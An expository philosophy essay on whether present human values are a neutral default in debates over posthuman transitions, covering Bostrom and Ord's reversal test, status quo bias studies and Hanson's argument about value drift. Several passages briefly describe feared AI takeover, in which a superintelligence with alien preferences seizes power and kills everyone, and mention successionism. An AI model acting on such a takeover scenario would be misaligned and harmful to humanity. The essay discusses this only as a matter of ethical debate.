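# Is the Status Quo a Neutral Default in Arguments Against Posthuman Transitions?

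## What counts as the status quo, a default and a posthuman transition

A posthuman transition is a change after which the most capable or most powerful beings are no longer humans as we know them. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a change would be good, and also about where the argument should start. Many opponents treat the status quo, the present state of affairs, as a default that needs no defence, so that only people who want to leave it must give reasons. Critics reply that a preference for the present needs reasons like any other, and that the present would not last anyway.

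Both sides appear in an exchange from September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that current methods of AI development would end in a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences". They compared AI training to natural selection, which produced humans who like ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception. An observer of that process would have struggled to foresee these preferences, and they argued that an AI's makers are no better able to foresee what it will want once it is powerful. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) replied on the day the book came out. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argued that their reasoning "applies to any changed descendants, not just AIs". Our great-grandchildren will also have more power than we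 do and want things that nobody can predict today, so if that is enough to condemn AI successors, it is enough to condemn our great-grandchildren too.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in a recorded conversation with Hanson, that he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to differ. In another conversation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson added that people in Yudkowsky's camp fear successors whose pursuits are so trivial that no human would see any value in them, rather than difference as such. Frank Lantz paraphrased both conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. The two sides therefore disagree about how much values would change under AI, and also about whether the amount of change is what matters.

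### Posthumans and the routes to them

The word "posthuman" has no settled meaning, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspected that it caused more confusion than clarity. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He named three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. By this definition, a woman who is still vigorous at 170 is a posthuman even if her mind is ordinary.

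The definition mentions no values. A being could satisfy it with all the loves and loyalties of a present-day schoolteacher, or with none of them, so whether posthumans would care about different things is a further question. The definition also sorts individuals, whereas a transition happens to a civilisation. One vigorous 170-year-old does not make a transition; for that, beings of a new kind have to become the most capable or powerful ones around. The phrase is in current use. The show notes to The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview that Daniel Faggella conducted with Hanson, give the podcast's subject as "artificial general intelligence and the posthuman transition". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

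Three routes could lead there, and they differ in how values would get across.

Enhancement alters people who already exist, or their children. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses the example of a safe and affordable genetic technique for raising intelligence. Whatever enhanced people come to care about develops from lives that began as ordinary human ones. Bostrom describes a gradual process in which someone gives up four hours of television a day for a jazz band, then spends less time in the pub and more with friends who help political prisoners, and by the age of 170 is playing games that draw on faculties no human has now. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the two sides of the debate over enhancement. Transhumanists want the technologies to be widely available and want individuals to choose among them. Bioconservatives, including Leon Kass, Francis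 Fukuyama and Bill McKibben, generally oppose using technology to modify human nature.

Uploading makes a digital copy of a human mind, which then runs as software. Hanson calls such copies "ems". An accurate copy would start with the original's values, though these could change later.

AI successors take what they do from humanity through training and design, rather than starting from a human life or a copied human mind. Hanson still counts them as descendants, because they could inherit human ideas and choices, such as a preference for democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to make sure they do. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It concerns only this kind of transition, so a person can reject successionism and still welcome human enhancement.

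### Drift, lock-in and alignment

Value drift is change over time in what people, cultures or successors care about, whether or not anyone chose it. Hanson's examples, in Lantz's paraphrase, include the loss of ancestral gods and of respect for family lineage. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. Some drift is endorsed change, meaning that people who held the old values would accept the new ones on informed reflection. Mowshowitz thinks that most people of the past would come to accept the rejection of slavery in this way. Other drift might horrify people who held the old values, however much they learned.

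Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Value lock-in* uses a stricter definition, under which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Lock-in is a central worry of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He reasoned that software can be copied exactly and need not die, so an AGI could carry somebody's values forward indefinitely. In a later post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?* (2025), he added other mechanisms, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the ability of beings to modify themselves. He was not very confident that any of this would happen, but he thought it likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

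Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the book, that the term "value lock-in" covers two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition among many changing groups selects among their values until the fittest are the most common, so drift itself ends in lock-in. Someone who dislikes both drift and lock-in therefore has to want values to keep changing, but for good reasons.

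Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects want or value. The definition has to specify a time, because an AI that perfectly matched the people of 2026 would no longer match the people of 2126 if their values had changed and its own had not. Hanson agreed when Mowshowitz suggested that, on Hanson's view, alignment is easy in the short run, if it means getting roughly good behaviour from near-future systems, but impossible in the long run, if it means guaranteeing that they never change radically.

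### Four senses of "default"

"Status quo" can mean the present state of affairs or the course it is already on. When the present state is changing by itself, it is impossible to preserve both. For example, a person who wants to preserve the status quo in human values might want to keep the values of 2026 or to let values go on changing as they always have.

"Default" is more ambiguous. It generally means what people assume, expect or do unless they have a reason to do otherwise, and writers on posthumans use it in at least four ways.

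A default is often a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, and Bostrom writes of the "default route of aging, disease, and death". Neither is a recommendation. Ageing continues if everyone does nothing, whereas the AI forecast applies only once somebody has built superhuman AI.

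A default may instead be a moral baseline, the state against which an outcome counts as a harm or a benefit. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which changing the baseline changed people's choices. Subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group read about the same two options, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these subjects, 78 percent chose D.

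A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. A and B are described relative to a world in which everyone dies, so each survivor is a gain, while C and D are described relative to a world in which nobody dies, so each death is a loss. Credit card companies understood this when they lobbied for the difference between the cash price and the card price to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge". The experiment shows how people respond to a baseline, but it cannot establish which baseline is correct, including whether to compare an AI transition with humanity as it is or with humanity as it would otherwise become.

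In a debate, the default is the position that stands if nobody offers any reasons. The other side has the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons. Bostrom and Ord wanted to move that burden. They suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, which they define as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Under their test for this bias, the reversal test, anyone who thinks that both more and less of something would be bad has to explain why the present amount is best. Because the definition covers only inappropriate preferences, a person who prefers the present for a good reason has no bias. They also conceded that opponents could accuse them in return of a bias in favour of the new.

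A default can be a rule for what to do while people are still undecided. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable and safe period in which humanity works out what a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Hanson replied that only strong central powers could make the world wait, and that those powers might themselves stop values from changing. A worldwide wait of several centuries would be an enormous departure from the world's current course, so the cautious default here is very different from a forecast of what will happen.

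Ageing shows how the present can be the default in one sense but not in another. Suppose a healthy woman of sixty can take a pill that would preserve her current health for another century. Her current health is not the default as a forecast, because without the pill she will age, fall ill and die. It is quite plausibly the default as a moral baseline, because if her knees fail she will count that as a loss compared with her health now. In a debate over the pill, its maker would have to show that it was safe, but nobody would have to defend ageing. And if she cannot decide and puts the pill in a drawer, she will continue to age rather than keep her present health.

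Bostrom conjectured that most people would take a real pill of this kind, whatever they say in the abstract. In one survey he cited, only 27 percent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or older, yet 64 percent said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without tobacco, alcohol or stress.

If Hanson is right about drift, present human values are in the same position as the woman's health. They might still be the right baseline for measuring losses, but they would not last if everyone left things alone.

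### The argument under examination

Few opponents of a posthuman transition write their reasoning out in full. A fair reconstruction of the part that critics attack has three steps:

1. A posthuman transition would replace present human values with others.
2. Replacing present human values would be a loss.
3. Therefore people should resist the transition unless someone justifies it.

Step 1 has force only if we forecast that present values would otherwise survive. Step 2 uses those values as a moral baseline. Under the conclusion, step 3, anyone undecided should resist the transition unless someone justifies it, which sets both a decision rule and a burden of proof. An opponent of the transition who justifies one of these defaults still has to justify the others. Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2, because a loss can come with larger gains. The argument needs a further premise that whoever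 would cause losses of this kind bears the burden of proof.

"Loss" is also ambiguous. Bostrom separates the objection that posthuman lives would be worse than human lives from the objection that it would be bad for us to become or create posthumans even if their lives were at least as good as ours. Either objection would support step 2, but each would need different evidence. He separates both from objections about risk, cost and harm to society, which do not depend on the value of posthuman lives.

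Yudkowsky and Soares could give up this argument and keep their main conclusion, because they forecast that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which is a harm on almost any baseline. Hanson's reply addresses the killing as well as the loss of value. He wrote that by the same reasoning, any changed descendants would kill anyone less powerful, and he took this as a sign that the reasoning proves too much.

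There are four positions on the three steps. Bostrom and Ord argue that preferring the present needs a reason, so they dispute the burden of proof in step 3 and question the basis for the judgement of loss in step 2. Hanson disputes the forecast behind step 1, because he expects present values to give way to others with or without AI. Conservatives about value defend step 2. They hold that existing valuable things give reasons to keep them even when something better could replace them, and some also appeal to partiality, the extra weight that people give to their own group, kind or attachments. Others hold that rapid change through AI would be harmful. They defend resistance to such a transition without relying on step 2, because the damage they object to would occur even if the replacement of values were no loss in itself.

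## The case that preferring the present needs a reason

Bostrom and Ord asked only whether raising human intelligence would have good long-term consequences on balance. They left open whether some enhancements might be wrong whatever their consequences. They thought even the narrower question had no rigorous answer, because nobody can predict how a more intelligent population would change its politics and culture, and even someone with a complete list of the changes might not know whether to welcome them. People who marry or campaign for a major reform face the same two uncertainties and rely on intuition. If a bias distorts their intuitions, removing it may improve their judgement more than gathering further facts would.

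Bostrom and Ord argue that, since experiments suggest people tend to favour whatever they already have, it is reasonable to suspect the same tendency in moral judgements about enhancement. They propose the reversal test as a way to check a particular judgement for this tendency.

### Experiments on status quo bias

In one experiment, students filled in a short questionnaire and received a reward. One group got decorated mugs, another got large Swiss chocolate bars, and everyone could then swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". About 90 percent kept what they had. The experimenters had assigned the rewards at random, so about half the students should have ended up with the one they liked less. (Suppose that 70 percent of students prefer mugs and that the groups are the same size. Then 30 percent of the mug owners and 70 percent of the chocolate owners should want to swap, which is half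 of everybody. Any other division of tastes gives the same total.)

Bostrom and Ord did not base their case on the mug result, since the students may simply have become fond of their mugs, which is not an error. But in ethics, someone judging whether a policy would be good for the world cannot defend her verdict by saying that she likes things as they are.

They thought fondness was a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo. Some of these customers had much more reliable service than others, and all of them chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which the survey labelled as the status quo. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable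 service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. Unlike the students, these customers had not been randomly assigned to their groups. A household that has lived with power cuts for years may own torches and a gas stove, and so have less to gain from a better supply. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the two groups kept their own service, and chose the other group's, at nearly the same rates.

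William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser avoided the problem in 1988 by using hypothetical choices. Their subjects imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose how to invest it. When the instructions added that much of the money was already in one of the investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in tax and fees, that investment became much more popular. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated this scenario and three others from the same paper in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in the scenarios about investing, dividing a budget and choosing between college jobs, but no substantial support in the fourth, about the colour of a wagon. They did not rerun the mug exchange or the electricity survey, so their results confirm the general effect but do not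 test the percentages from those two studies.

The cause of the effect is less certain. People often have sensible reasons to stick with a familiar option, because doing so avoids switching costs and the option has already proved tolerable. Xiao and colleagues concluded that such reasons could not explain the bias on their own, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found the bias even after ruling out switching costs and describing every option in similar detail. Bostrom and Ord pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, replied that much of the evidence for it is weak or ambiguous, and that inertia could also produce the results.

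This matters when applying the experiments to ethics. A critic of enhancement who weighs losses too heavily will judge the future wrongly, as an investor might. Inertia may explain why some of the students with mugs never raised the card, but it doesn't explain why someone would write a book against genetic engineering. The experiments therefore justify little more than a suspicion about moral judgements. Bostrom and Ord themselves wrote that it is "hard to prove irrationality or bias", which is why they needed a second step.

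### The reversal test

Critics of cognitive enhancement predicted that more intelligent people would grow bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that anyone would benefit if everyone were enhanced, and wondered what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there. Bostrom and Ord responded by asking about the opposite change, whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent if there were a safe way to do it.

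Hardly anyone who opposes raising average human intelligence thinks that lowering it would be good. But a person who rejects both changes seems to believe that average intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord illustrated why this is surprising with a graph that plots how good the consequences are for society against the level of a trait. Such a curve may have a few peaks, but almost all of it slopes, and anywhere on a slope a small change in one direction is an improvement. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current human level lay exactly on a peak. So anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present position "cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If no good explanation appears, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

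The President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body, came close to testing its own position in this way. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that a very long life might be worth less to the person living it, and asked whether people should then give up some of the years they had gained over the previous century. It answered that it would not want shorter lives, but that it did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord replied that if the council thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it owed its readers an argument. American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century, so a council reasoning the same way in 1900 would have defended an average thirty years lower.

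Some opponents of enhancement pass the test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he also seems to think that parents already control their children too much. He would welcome less control, so he doesn't need to believe that the current level is a local optimum. A preference for the present can also pass the test. If everybody could become four inches taller, the gain would be negligible and clothes, vehicles and doorways would no longer fit, which is a good reason to leave average height alone.

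The height example shows a problem with the official wording of the burden of proof. Somebody who objects to the cost of new doorways need only believe that neither change is worth making, not that the present height is the best possible. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that Bostrom and Ord's characterisation of the test needs modifying and their account of the burden of proof needs clarifying. On the more defensible reading, the burden is to explain why either change would do more harm than good overall, including the cost of making it.

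### Four ways to meet the burden

Bostrom and Ord considered four explanations an opponent of cognitive enhancement might give. They accepted that each can succeed for some traits, but argued that none succeeds for intelligence.

One reason to prefer the present is that evolution may already have optimised human traits. If a larger heart had helped our ancestors, people with larger hearts would have left more descendants, so the average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one. Intelligence is different because it evolved under conditions that no longer hold. Abstract reasoning is far more useful in an office than it was on the savanna. A large brain needs a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have missed improvements that depend on several mutations at once,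 whereas an engineer can start from the goal and work backwards. And natural selection favours traits that leave the most descendants, whether or not they make lives go well, and these may include a capacity for plunder and cruelty.

An opponent can instead appeal to transition costs. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but it is unclear whether the United States should take the trouble to switch. More intelligent children would likewise need new school curricula, harder games and perhaps extra help if their parents were of ordinary ability. Bostrom and Ord replied that society would bear these costs once but enjoy the benefits permanently. They added that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that clever children already grow up with less clever parents. They admitted that nobody can add up every cost and benefit, so the final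 judgment depends on intuitions that status quo bias might affect. They designed a second version of the test partly to address this problem.

A more serious worry is that a posthuman transition could go badly wrong, even if our present state is not the best one. Bostrom and Ord answered that such a change could also bring unexpected benefits, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected harms are larger. They imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, still less poetry or humour. More intelligence might also reduce some dangers, such as pandemics or threats that nobody yet understands.

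The example shows that a being can be too limited to foresee great benefits. But modern humans judge those benefits to be great by tastes the tribe did not have. An *Australopithecus* who cared only about her own kind and its way of life might have rejected the twenty-first century even after hearing an accurate description of it. Whether she would have been mistaken is the question that divides people over posthumans, and the example assumes that she would have been.

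The last explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that we ought to benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we have no general moral reason to create new people just because their lives would be excellent. Bostrom and Ord replied that existing people have reasons to want more capable children, who could look after them in old age and find cures for their diseases. Existing people could also benefit from enhancement directly. Since everyone agrees that it would be foolish to lower our intelligence by eating lead paint, anyone who refuses a small gain in intelligence has to explain why the present level is exactly right.

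They were less confident about radical enhancement, which might change someone so much that she became a different person. That could be bad for the original person. They compared this with childhood, since people do not regret that children grow up into adults with very different minds. The comparison helps somewhat with a person who develops slowly over a long life, but not with AI successors, because no existing human grows up into one.

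Bostrom and Ord wrote that they knew of no other arguments in the literature that could meet the burden. Clarke argued that they missed another way to meet it. Their list also leaves out the reason that conservatives about value, such as Jacob Nebel and G. A. Cohen, give for keeping what exists.

### The poisoned water supply

The double reversal test begins with a scenario in which a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Nobody can remove the chemical, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord wrote that people should surely take it.

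Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover while the effect of the therapy remains, and they will become more intelligent than anyone was before the disaster. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone gives them the same result that cognitive enhancement would have given a society whose water was always clean. Bostrom and Ord concluded that if the result is good in one case, there is a strong presumption that it is good in the other.

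The story separates the two senses of "status quo". When the poison arrives, people act to preserve the present state. When it disappears, they do nothing, which preserves the existing course of events. Someone who approves of both decisions ends up with an enhanced population, although each decision preserved the status quo in the sense that seemed natural at the time.

Bostrom and Ord claimed that a person's verdict on the second decision already takes account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. For instance, someone who thought higher intelligence would be too disruptive could favor adding more poison. Christian Weidemann, writing on the ethics of nanotechnology in 2009, objected that the double reversal test can confuse the issue, because for many enhancements the practical question is how the costs of transition compare with the benefits.

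The details of the story support him. By the time the poison disappears, doctors have treated everyone, somebody has paid for it, and years of use have revealed any side effects. A society with clean water would have to pay those costs and run those risks for the enhancement alone. The second decision does include the costs of living with higher intelligence, such as new curricula, but it leaves out the cost of getting there. Bostrom and Ord can fairly answer that this omission is small because they were discussing a safe, affordable therapy. Nobody can simply assume the same of a posthuman transition, because the expense and danger of getting there are a large part of the disagreement in that debate.

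### Why very large changes are different

Bostrom and Ord thought their tests applied to any continuous parameter, and suggested using them on health span, concentration, emotional well-being and the need for sleep. Health span and cognition are central to Bostrom's definition of a posthuman, so the tests apply directly to the first steps towards posthumanity. A person who would oppose both adding five healthy years to the average life and removing five needs to explain why the current average is better than either.

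The reversal test is harder to apply to a posthuman transition, which might alter dozens of traits at once, along with institutions and the balance of power. A transition may also have no opposite. The reverse of raising intelligence is lowering it, but replacing humanity with AI has no obvious reverse, so an opponent of that change cannot contradict herself by rejecting its reverse too. Clarke argued on more general grounds that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised.

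Large changes are a problem for the reversal test even when they affect a single trait. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord conceded that the test tends to give "a less definite verdict" when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Suppose that people now live to 80, that the ideal lifespan is 100, and that lifespans get steadily worse for society the further they are from the ideal. Adding ten years would be an improvement, but adding 60 would make things worse, since 140 is twice as far from the ideal as 80 is. Removing 60 would be worse still. It is therefore right to reject both 60-year changes, even though the present lifespan is not the best one.

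The point becomes much stronger when many traits change together. A geometric model that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised for thinking about mutations makes a good illustration, though Bostrom and Ord did not use it. Imagine a space with one dimension for each trait that matters. The present is one point in this space and the optimum is another, at a distance *d*. Things are worse the further a society is from the optimum. Now the society takes a step of length *r* in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the straight line to the optimum, then the square of the new distance is

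*d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos θ.

This is less than *d*² only if cos θ is greater than *r*/2*d*. For a step of length *d*, cos θ must be greater than one half, so the step has to point within 60 degrees of the optimum. On a flat surface, 120 of the 360 degrees qualify, so the chance of improvement is 1/3. In three dimensions it is 1/4, and in ten about 6 percent. A step of length 2*d* or more never brings an improvement, because a cosine cannot be greater than one.

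| Number of traits | Chance that a random step of *d*/10 helps | Chance that a random step of *d* helps | Chance that a step of *d* and its exact reverse both do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 44.2% | 5.9% | 88.3% |

The last column is the most relevant to the reversal test. With one trait, a step of length *d* must help in one direction or the other, so it is odd to reject both. With ten traits, the step and its reverse both do harm about 88 percent of the time, so a person who rejects both is probably right, and rejecting both is not evidence of bias. For steps a tenth as long, the figure is only about 12 percent, even with ten traits, so the test is still a good one for small changes.

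One reply is that a posthuman transition need not be a random step. If people choose a direction within 60 degrees of the optimum, a step of length *d* will improve matters, however many traits are involved. They could also move in short stages and turn back when things got worse. Enhancing existing people over several generations might work this way. The model also leaves out the possibility of a distant second peak that only a long jump could reach.

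This reply is correct, but it changes what supporters of a transition have to show. Aiming requires some knowledge of where the optimum is and where the step will lead. Bostrom and Ord assume that nobody can reliably predict or evaluate the long-term consequences of enhancement. Their argument still works for a small change, because one of two opposite directions will usually help and people can try one and see. But a single enormous change made in such ignorance is unlikely to succeed, so anyone who recommends one needs evidence that it is well aimed. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI developers have any such evidence.

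In another footnote, Bostrom and Ord sketched a route to large changes by way of small ones. They imagined a series of disasters like the one with the water supply. Each time, a therapy offsets the damage, and intelligence rises when the poison disappears. By the end, average intelligence is far higher than it is today. They challenged the reader to name a stage at which people should refuse the therapy or keep the poison. That is difficult, and the people at each stage would have the experience of earlier stages to guide them. But the people who approve of the tenth therapy have minds that the first nine helped to form. Their approval would satisfy somebody who wants each generation to be content with the next one, but not somebody who wants the final result to be acceptable to the people who started.

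### Disputing the demand for reasons

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, he argued, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect anyone who refuses to prepare for an unknown future of cognitive enhancement to justify the refusal. He compared this with creationists who want schools to teach their doctrine unless biologists can offer absolute proof of evolution. He was equally critical of opponents of enhancement who accept the burden and write lengthy replies. In his view, both sides treat a remote possibility as though it were imminent, and waste a limited supply of ethical concern that present technologies need.

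Part of this objection does not apply to Bostrom and Ord, who ask for an explanation only from people who have already judged that both more and less of a trait would be bad. They do not ask for one from people who have no opinion about enhancement or would rather think about something else. Human-level AI is also a less remote subject than it was when Nordmann gave it as an example of an incredible future. Several large companies now say they are trying to build it.

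He also accused Bostrom and Ord of presenting a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement. Their example about height counts against this charge, because in it they accept a reason for keeping height as it is that does not depend on believing any height is perfect. Nordmann acknowledged that the charge does not straightforwardly apply to the double reversal test. But he thought this second test exposed a deeper fault, the assumption that a human being is a collection of parameters that engineers can optimise separately.

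Bostrom and Ord can meet a modest version of that complaint. Suppose greater intelligence also makes people less patient and more ambitious. A small increase will still be good or bad overall, and if it is bad, a small decrease ought to be good. Connections between traits make the effect harder to predict, but they don't explain why an increase and a decrease would both be harmful. Nordmann's stronger claim is that human beings are historical creatures and that adding up consequences is the wrong way to evaluate what they become. The reversal tests cannot answer this, since Bostrom and Ord designed them for judgements about consequences and said the tests could not fully address other moral objections.

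People can also be biased in favor of new technology. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, accepted that status quo bias can make people too pessimistic about new technology, but argued that opposing forces may be just as strong. He called the sources of unwarranted optimism "progress bias" and proposed a separate test for reducing it. Someone who has applied the reversal test to a preference for the present has therefore checked for only one of the two biases, and enthusiasts for posthumans have as much reason to suspect their own intuitions as people who prefer the present.

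Even with both biases removed, the reversal test treats the present as fixed until somebody changes it. That simplification is reasonable for average height or intelligence over a few years, but much less so for human values over a few centuries. If human values are already changing, an opponent of a posthuman transition has to say whether she wants to stop that change, and at what point, or whether she objects only to some of the ways they might change.

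## The case that value drift is normal and cannot be prevented

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made advanced AI seem less like science fiction, Hanson argued that human values would soon change enormously whether or not anyone built AI successors. He started from three premises:

1. Humans are culturally plastic, as anthropologists have shown in great detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track the rates of technological and economic change.
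3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

He concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and habits. They will be "unaligned" in the sense that people use for AI. If the change comes quickly enough, many of us will still be alive to meet them, and they will be more powerful than we are. We might hope that they would let us retire and live off our investments. Hanson thought we could not count on this if a single decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would bring at current rates. (That would be a hundredfold acceleration. A fiftyfold one would fit five hundred years into the decade.)

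Hanson thought this future was close to the one that frightens people most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics rather than flesh, but he doubted that this could matter much. It would also change faster, which he found implausible, and would be less likely to respect the property of the people it had overtaken.

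He inferred that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In four decades of talking to audiences, he had found that people are vaguely optimistic until somebody describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it can't happen, but language models made that harder. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for Quillette that April, he attributed the alarm partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance". He worried that the world would vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ended.

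This diagnosis is weaker than the argument it accompanies. Hanson's evidence is mostly his own experience of audiences, and people who dislike change in general may still be right about a particular change. One reader replied that he and many of his friends welcome new technology and fear superhuman AI for specific reasons. Hanson conceded in the Quillette essay that open-ended change might be worth worrying about. He wrote that change has benefited us so far, but perhaps we were lucky, and people who like where they are might reasonably want to stop there, or to create central powers that permit only widely approved changes. He thought this might be worth considering, but that AI "isn't the fundamental problem here".

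The claims that value drift is usual, unavoidable and acceptable don't follow from one another, though it is easy to come away from Hanson's argument believing all three. Smallpox was usual for centuries, but it turned out to be avoidable, and nobody had thought it acceptable. If drift is usual, opponents of a posthuman transition can't assume that present values will survive if everyone leaves things alone. If it is unavoidable, they can't preserve those values whatever they do, but they can still object to the drift unless it is also acceptable.

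### How much the three premises establish

Premise 2 supports the claim that drift is usual, and few people on either side deny it. Historical evidence is needed to determine how far values, as opposed to customs and beliefs, have changed.

Premise 3 matters more than it may seem, because without it our great-grandchildren might differ from us only about as much as we differ from our great-grandparents. That is a lot, but it is not what people fear from AI. Growth has accelerated before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi notes that growth was much slower in the agricultural period than in the industrial one, and thinks it would be imprudent to rule out another such jump.

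But something has to cause the jump. One candidate is AI that can do nearly all human work, including improving AI. Another is an economy of uploaded minds, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Both are posthuman transitions. Some other technology might do it, as the steam engine once did, but Hanson does not name one in his premises. If only AI or uploaded minds can make change fifty times faster, a world that avoids both will drift much more slowly. A century of change at Hanson's rate would then take five thousand years. His conclusion might still be true eventually, but an opponent of AI could fairly say that five thousand years is a long time to keep something she values.

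Premise 1 raises a different problem because it does not specify how much human values can change. Hanson has written that he sees no obvious limits to the values humans can express, and so no reason for people who worry about value drift to focus on AI. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, disagreed when a reader quoted this passage to him. He thought that human biology creates at least "very strong biases toward certain values", which AI systems would not need to share. If so, human values might stay within a limited range even over a thousand years of drift, and AI values could quickly move outside that range.

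Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but he expects AIs to resemble us in practice because they will take over roles that humans once filled, and those roles require it. He limits this prediction to "the shorter run", though, while his case for expecting alien human descendants concerns the longer run. Once most of the economy consists of AIs dealing with other AIs, few roles may still require them to resemble us.

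### Changes that nobody chose

Garfinkel nonetheless agrees with much of Hanson's picture. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he questioned the common description of AI risk as humanity "losing control of its future", because he doubted that humanity had ever controlled it. Over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, states should grow more complex, slavery should become common or social hierarchies should become stricter. Nobody really chose the modern world either, or even understood it as it arrived. As long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial, he wrote, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He allowed for a few exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence has lasted.

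Garfinkel still saw reason to worry about AI. He thought its outcome could be much worse by our values than farming's was by the values of foragers. Whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less power to choose it. He illustrated this with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

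Garfinkel suggested that people who fear a loss of control should say which outcome they fear. They might fear that even the most powerful humans will have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or they might think that humanity has a rare chance to take control of its future through strong coordination, and could waste it. Any of these could happen even if AI systems behaved as their users intended. Garfinkel compared a wasted chance with the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics rather than engineering.

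His examples concern ways of life more than values. Becoming less egalitarian or keener on slavery was not what led foragers to take up farming. He thought changes in values followed, to a significant extent, changes in technology and the economy. He guessed that without those technological and economic changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stood still, he answered, "Certainly not arbitrarily far."

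A reader offered vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and last a very long time, but still thought technology explained more over sufficiently long periods.

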